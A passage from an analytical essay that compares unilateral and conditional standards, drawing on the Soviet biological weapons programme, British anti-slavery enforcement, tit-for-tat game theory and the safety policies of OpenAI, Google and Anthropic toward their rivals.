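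The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on weapons, and over the next two decades Soviet scientists prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Russia has never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors, and the American government has judged in recent reports that Russia still has an offensive programme.

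The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s, so American restraint did not start it. Restraint may not have done much to expand the programme either, since Soviet scientists had been warning that their country was falling behind in molecular biology. But many Soviet officials apparently did not believe that the United States had stopped. American intelligence may have encouraged this doubt. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that double agents had fed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. If Soviet leaders believed those reports, they may have thought they were matching a rival that was cheating, a belief that inspections might have corrected.

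The United States was probably not much worse off for keeping its word. Soviet anthrax and smallpox would have been just as dangerous to Americans if the United States had kept stocks of its own. Protection depended on vaccines, detectors and medicines, which the treaty allowed, and retaliation depended on nuclear weapons. American biological weapons would have strengthened deterrence only if Soviet leaders had doubted that the United States would use nuclear weapons but believed it would use biological ones.

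American agencies underestimated the Soviet programme for years, and the United States was poorly prepared for smallpox, against which it had stopped routine vaccination in 1972. The strongest argument against the stricter standard is that the treaty contributed to these failures by making the country complacent. But the United States could have improved its intelligence and defences without making any weapons. It is easier to conclude that the restraint did little harm when nobody ever exploited it, and a war would have tested that conclusion much more severely.

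### What helped others to follow

Setting an example did little to change the main rivals in any of these cases. The best evidence from Britain is the difference between periods of its campaign against the slave trade. Between 1815 and 1835 it set an example and collected promises, but the trade went on. Results improved once it could search ships. The American bribery law likewise had little visible effect on foreign competitors for twenty years, until a treaty and the reach of American prosecutors brought many of them under similar rules. Nobody was responsible for checking compliance with the biological weapons treaty, and the most important rival cheated on a huge scale.

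Power helped these states in two ways. The Royal Navy and American prosecutors could put pressure on rivals, while Britain's wealth and America's nuclear weapons let those countries survive when rivals took advantage. Nixon's decision succeeded mainly for the second reason. It didn't stop the Soviet Union, but the United States could survive being wrong about Soviet intentions.

The cases also differ in what restraint achieved when nobody followed. Each voyage that a British slave ship did not make kept Britain from enslaving the people it would have carried, even if a Portuguese ship later took others. A company that stops bribing no longer corrupts the officials it deals with. But weapons in storage had not yet harmed an enemy, so the case for destroying them depended more on whether doing so would make their use less likely. Abolition would therefore still have done good if Pitt had been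 wrong about France, whereas Nixon's decision depended on his being right about nuclear deterrence.

Power and treaties can also be misused or abandoned. British warships attacked ships in the harbours of a country at peace with Britain, and a government that controls an anti-bribery law can use it against foreign competitors. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), a history of humanitarian intervention, describes the agreements against the slave trade as one of the first international treaty regimes, with military enforcement of a humanitarian norm central to it. People who admire the result have to decide whether they would accept the same method from a state whose moral judgement they trust less.

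Three selected cases can't establish a general rule. They are famous partly because the country that went first was among the most powerful in the world and kept its standard for decades. Revolutionary France abolished slavery in its colonies in the 1790s, but Napoleon restored it in 1802, and a list of only lasting reforms would omit that case. Kaufmann and Pape found only one clear example of a state making such large sacrifices for a moral cause abroad. Power, treaties and monitoring also tended to occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

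The cases are more useful for disproving sweeping claims, since one counterexample is enough. Rivals do not always follow a good example, as the Soviet Union showed. But a country that goes first is not always left alone permanently, because many of Britain's rivals and America's competitors eventually accepted rules they had resisted.

Denmark, a small country, decided to end its slave trade fifteen years before Britain did. But it had no fleet that could stop Portuguese or Spanish slave ships, and the Atlantic trade continued for more than sixty years after the Danish ban took effect.

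## Standards written to loosen when rivals do less

Denmark ended its slave trade without any assurance that larger countries would end theirs. A state or company that won't accept that risk can adopt a conditional standard instead of copying its rivals. This is a published rule that sets out in advance how it will change if rivals do more or less.

Suppose two ferry companies, North and South, compete on the same route and each inspects its ships 100 times a year. North could promise 100 inspections whatever South does, or it could copy South. Under a conditional standard, North would announce that it will do 100 inspections as long as South does at least 90, match South if South does fewer, and never do fewer than 80. South would then gain little by cutting to 85, because North would soon do the same. Passengers would know that North will do at least 80 inspections a year.

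### Tit for tat

The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested conditional rules in computer tournaments, which he described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Entrants submitted strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater got 5 and the other player got nothing.

Anatol Rapoport's tit for tat, the simplest entry, won the first tournament. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It won again in a second tournament with 62 entries, although the entrants knew how it had won the first.

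Axelrod thought tit for tat did well because it never cheats first, punishes cheating at once and forgives as soon as the opponent cooperates again. It is also easy to understand, so opponents could learn that they wouldn't gain by cheating. A conditional standard needs to be public for the same reason. But tit for tat never outscored its opponent in any single game. It won the tournaments by scoring well through cooperation with many different partners, so it is a poor choice for a ferry company that wants to beat its only rival.

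The tournaments also left out the difficulty of knowing what an opponent has just done and the harm that retaliation can do to others. If North cuts its inspections to punish South, for example, North's passengers bear the risk.

### How matching goes wrong

A single mistake can disrupt cooperation for a long time between two players who both use tit for tat. If one cheats by accident, the other cheats in the next round, the first retaliates in the round after that, and they keep taking turns cheating. Each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Another mistake may restore cooperation, or it may leave both cheating in every round for 1 point each.

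Standards that can vary by degree are more likely to fall gradually. Suppose North and South regularly adjust their number of inspections to match each other's, but each underestimates the other's number by 5 per cent. Both start at 100, think the other does 95, and cut to 95, then to about 90 at the next adjustment. After ten adjustments, each does 100 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 inspections, although neither meant to do less than the other.

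Each company will probably underestimate its rival more often than it overestimates it, because it knows about all its own precautions and only some of its rival's, and it saves money if it believes that the rival does little. If overestimates were equally common, many of the errors would cancel out.

The table shows how different rules would change the result.

| Rule the two companies follow | Inspections after ten adjustments |
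|---|---|
| Each matches what it thinks the other does | 60 |
| A shared auditor reduces the error from 5 to 1 per cent | 90 |
| Neither goes below 80 | 80 |
| Each announces cuts in advance, and the other corrects the error three times in ten | 70 |
| Each does 2 per cent more than it thinks the other does | 73 |
| Each ignores apparent shortfalls of less than 10 per cent | 100 |

Delay makes the standard fall more slowly but doesn't limit how far it falls. If the companies adjust every month, they reach 60 inspections in ten months, but if they must wait six months between adjustments, they are still at 90 after a year and have more time to discover the mistake.

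A fixed floor works whatever causes the slide, but each company must be able to afford it even against a rival that does no inspections. Ignoring small shortfalls gives the best result in the table, but a rival that knows about the allowance can cut its inspections to 95, which will look like just over 90, without triggering a response. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a similar remedy for tit for tat in 1992. Under Axelrod's scoring, their generous version overlooks cheating about one time in three, which is often enough to end a cycle of retaliation without making cheating worthwhile.

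### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

Some AI companies have written rules of this kind. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding what safeguards a dangerous model needs. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), which announced the revision, states that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI.

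The clause has four conditions. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's.

These conditions rule out acting on mere suspicion and make it harder to lower the standard secretly. But OpenAI judges its rival itself. An internal group of safety leaders makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI also doesn't promise notice before an adjustment, so the other developer may have no chance to correct a mistake.

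The promise to stay more protective than the rival sets a minimum that falls whenever the rival's standard does. In the ferry example, staying 2 per cent above the other company's apparent standard slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Each company would have had to stay about 5.3 per cent above that standard to cancel out the error.

The condition about overall risk relies on a version of the replacement argument, which holds that another dangerous system may add little risk if one is already available. Even when that is true of a single company, the combined increase from several can be large. If ten companies in turn each raise the total risk by 2 per cent and call the increase insignificant, the total rises by about 22 per cent, much as Glover's bandits emptied the villagers' plates one bean at a time.

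The clause could encourage a careless company to release a system, because others might then relax their rules and make the company look less irresponsible. It could also discourage the release, because any commercial advantage might not last. Both effects are probably weak, since OpenAI says only that it "may" respond.

The clause may not last much longer. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI was still applying it in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Later that month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI described further rules it was developing that would require it to make a structured argument about risk before continuing to train its most advanced models.

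### Google's pledge on weapons

Google changed a standard that was not conditional on what rivals did. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, the company published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed the list in February 2025.

Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, defended the new principles in a blog post. They cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it. The company promises in the new principles to maintain human oversight and respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

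Google therefore never has to judge whether a rival has behaved badly enough to release it from the pledge. But rivals also can't restore the pledge by behaving better. A conditional pledge might have ruled out weapons work unless a hostile state deployed similar weapons, and required Google to stop if that state stopped. The 2025 principles give rivals no such reason for restraint. They also leave Google free to build weapons that no rival has built, as long as it thinks the benefits substantially outweigh the risks.

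### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It would have had to pause regardless of what its competitors did.

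Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company explained that if one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Semafor quotes an executive as saying that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

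This is a serious argument, because a pause by the most careful company could make the world less safe. But Anthropic also acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen". It could have kept its promise to pause and added an exception for that situation, which would have left the promise in force until a careless competitor took advantage. Anthropic loosened its rule because of what it expected others to do, as Delaware did when few companies had left.

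The company's best answer is that the old promise was hard to apply. It says it can't yet specify which tests will show a model is dangerous or which safeguards will be enough, and that fixed lists of controls proved too rigid. An exception would also have required the company to make a difficult judgment about competitors whose work it can't inspect.

The version in force is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. An appendix makes three commitments that depend on competitors:

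1. If Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
2. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay as needed to do so.
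3. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

When the company is unsure about its rivals, OpenAI's stricter rule stays in force, but Anthropic's doesn't apply. OpenAI keeps its safeguards in place until it confirms that a rival has done worse, while Anthropic's duties to delay don't begin until it has evidence that its competitors are either far behind or safe.

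Neither of Anthropic's duties to delay covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. This is the situation that worried the company in February, and probably the one in which it would be most tempted to lower its standards. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but this does not commit it to pausing.

The duty that comes with being ahead can also end too early. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead, counts anything over two months as a significant lead, and needs nine months to make a model safe. If it stops while its nearest competitor continues at the same pace, the duty ends after four months, with five months of safety work still to do.

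The second commitment also gives competitors little reason to be open. It applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor is safe, so one company that conceals its safeguards prevents it from applying. A competitor that wants Anthropic to be bound has to disclose its own work and hope that the others do too.

Anthropic does keep some fixed minimums. It promises to maintain or strengthen its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. These include filters on model outputs, controls on who can get exemptions from the filters, and security measures. It also promises to publish regular risk reports. Its commitments are firmer for less advanced systems than for AI that could automate most AI research, where it writes that it can't guarantee safety on its own.

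Anthropic's approval rules are stricter than OpenAI's in one respect. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve its risk reports. If a decision to go ahead depends largely on the risks that competitors already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees meant to be independent of shareholders, must also approve the report. The company must also describe what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. Hobbes would probably have approved of this requirement, since he held that people who couldn't safely follow a rule had to work towards conditions in which everyone could.

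### Whether the conditions now apply

Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. The threshold can be met if Anthropic could replace all its research scientists and engineers with its models at no more than about five times the cost. It can also be met if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

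*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In a document about its newest model dated the day before, it reported that it didn't think that model had met the threshold. These statements are compatible, but they leave it unclear whether Anthropic "will imminently" have such a model, which is a condition of its first commitment.

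That commitment also needs clear evidence that no competitor is close. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's own assessment that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matches the company's powerful Mythos models at exploiting software flaws. Skill at hacking is different from skill at AI research, but such a small gap makes it harder to show that nobody else is near the threshold.

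Outsiders have also struggled to judge whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. METR, an evaluation group that had seen extensive private data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. If people with this much access are unsure about Anthropic, the company can hardly be confident about a competitor whose data it has never seen.

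### The dispute over Anthropic's strategy

The February change became part of a wider argument about whether Anthropic lives up to its principles. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists nine criticisms that Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, published in October 2026. One was that the company had given up its unilateral commitment to slow or stop. Others concerned its speed, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on AI that does AI research. Calvin also objected to a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law.

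Amodei replied by listing nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. Constantin reports that the company had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, it gave access to a few partners in cyber defence. Amodei wrote that the delay probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also cited strict biological safeguards that rivals use as a selling point against Anthropic, the company's refusal to sell to firms under Chinese control, and its support for a California safety law.

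He accepted that the company could have handled some matters on Calvin's list better, including the draft bill. He regarded the spending on computing power and research as ordinary business, and defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility.

The list is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who is often critical of the company, agrees that the costs were substantial, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced the decision in several cases. The list is weaker evidence that competitors followed, or that Anthropic would make a larger sacrifice if its survival were at stake. Delaying a release differs from pausing development, since a company can keep improving a model it hasn't released.

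Amodei's strategy is to keep Anthropic ahead, where he thinks it has the most influence over its rivals' standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the whole strategy, arguing that it leads competitors to build more powerful AI faster as well as more carefully. That is a bad trade if even the best company's precautions are inadequate. Amodei accepts that the strategy works to some extent from second place, so Anthropic could give up some speed without losing all its influence.

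### A delay and a proposal to pause

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main stage of training its next model until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei presented the delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident. The company will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make later models more capable.

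No competitor had to act first, so this was unilateral restraint that went beyond the written policy. The same day, OpenAI's leaders published an essay calling for safety limits, and their company had delayed training its most powerful models in September after a security failure. It is hard to say whether one company was following the other or both were responding to the same dangers.

The delay may not achieve much. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, delaying the training by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because other research continues. The 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic applied it throughout the period of rapid progress. The model is very uncertain,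 and Lifland thinks it slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay. He also sees some value in practising such restraint.

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. The difference between 14 days and at least 60 roughly indicates how much more restraint Amodei would accept if every competitor had to show it too.

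The AI Futures Project wants to go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, while the two countries negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

This proposal is also a conditional standard. Like tit for tat, it starts with restraint and loosens only after the other side refuses to cooperate. It has two familiar weaknesses. American officials would have to judge whether China was determined to race, and China could use the pause to catch up. The AI Futures Project would respond to the second by trying to slow China down as well.

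Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, and he thinks careful development can make the risks very small. Lifland expects making the risks that small to take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. The United States can slow down alone if making AI safe takes less time than its lead lasts. Otherwise, it needs an agreement with China, or it must eventually choose between losing the lead and continuing with unsafe AI.

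### Agreeing on a floor

Companies could avoid some of this guesswork by agreeing on a minimum standard and letting one auditor check them all. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that American competition law may discourage them from doing so. Competitors who agree to pause development could look like a cartel restricting output, even if their purpose is safety. Companies can achieve part of the same result by each publishing a conditional standard separately, but without a common auditor, each still has to judge the others.

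In its charter, as Felstead quotes it, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. This would help a careful rival when it most needs to slow down. But OpenAI decides whether the rival's values and caution are good enough, and it would have to do so just as it was about to lose the race.
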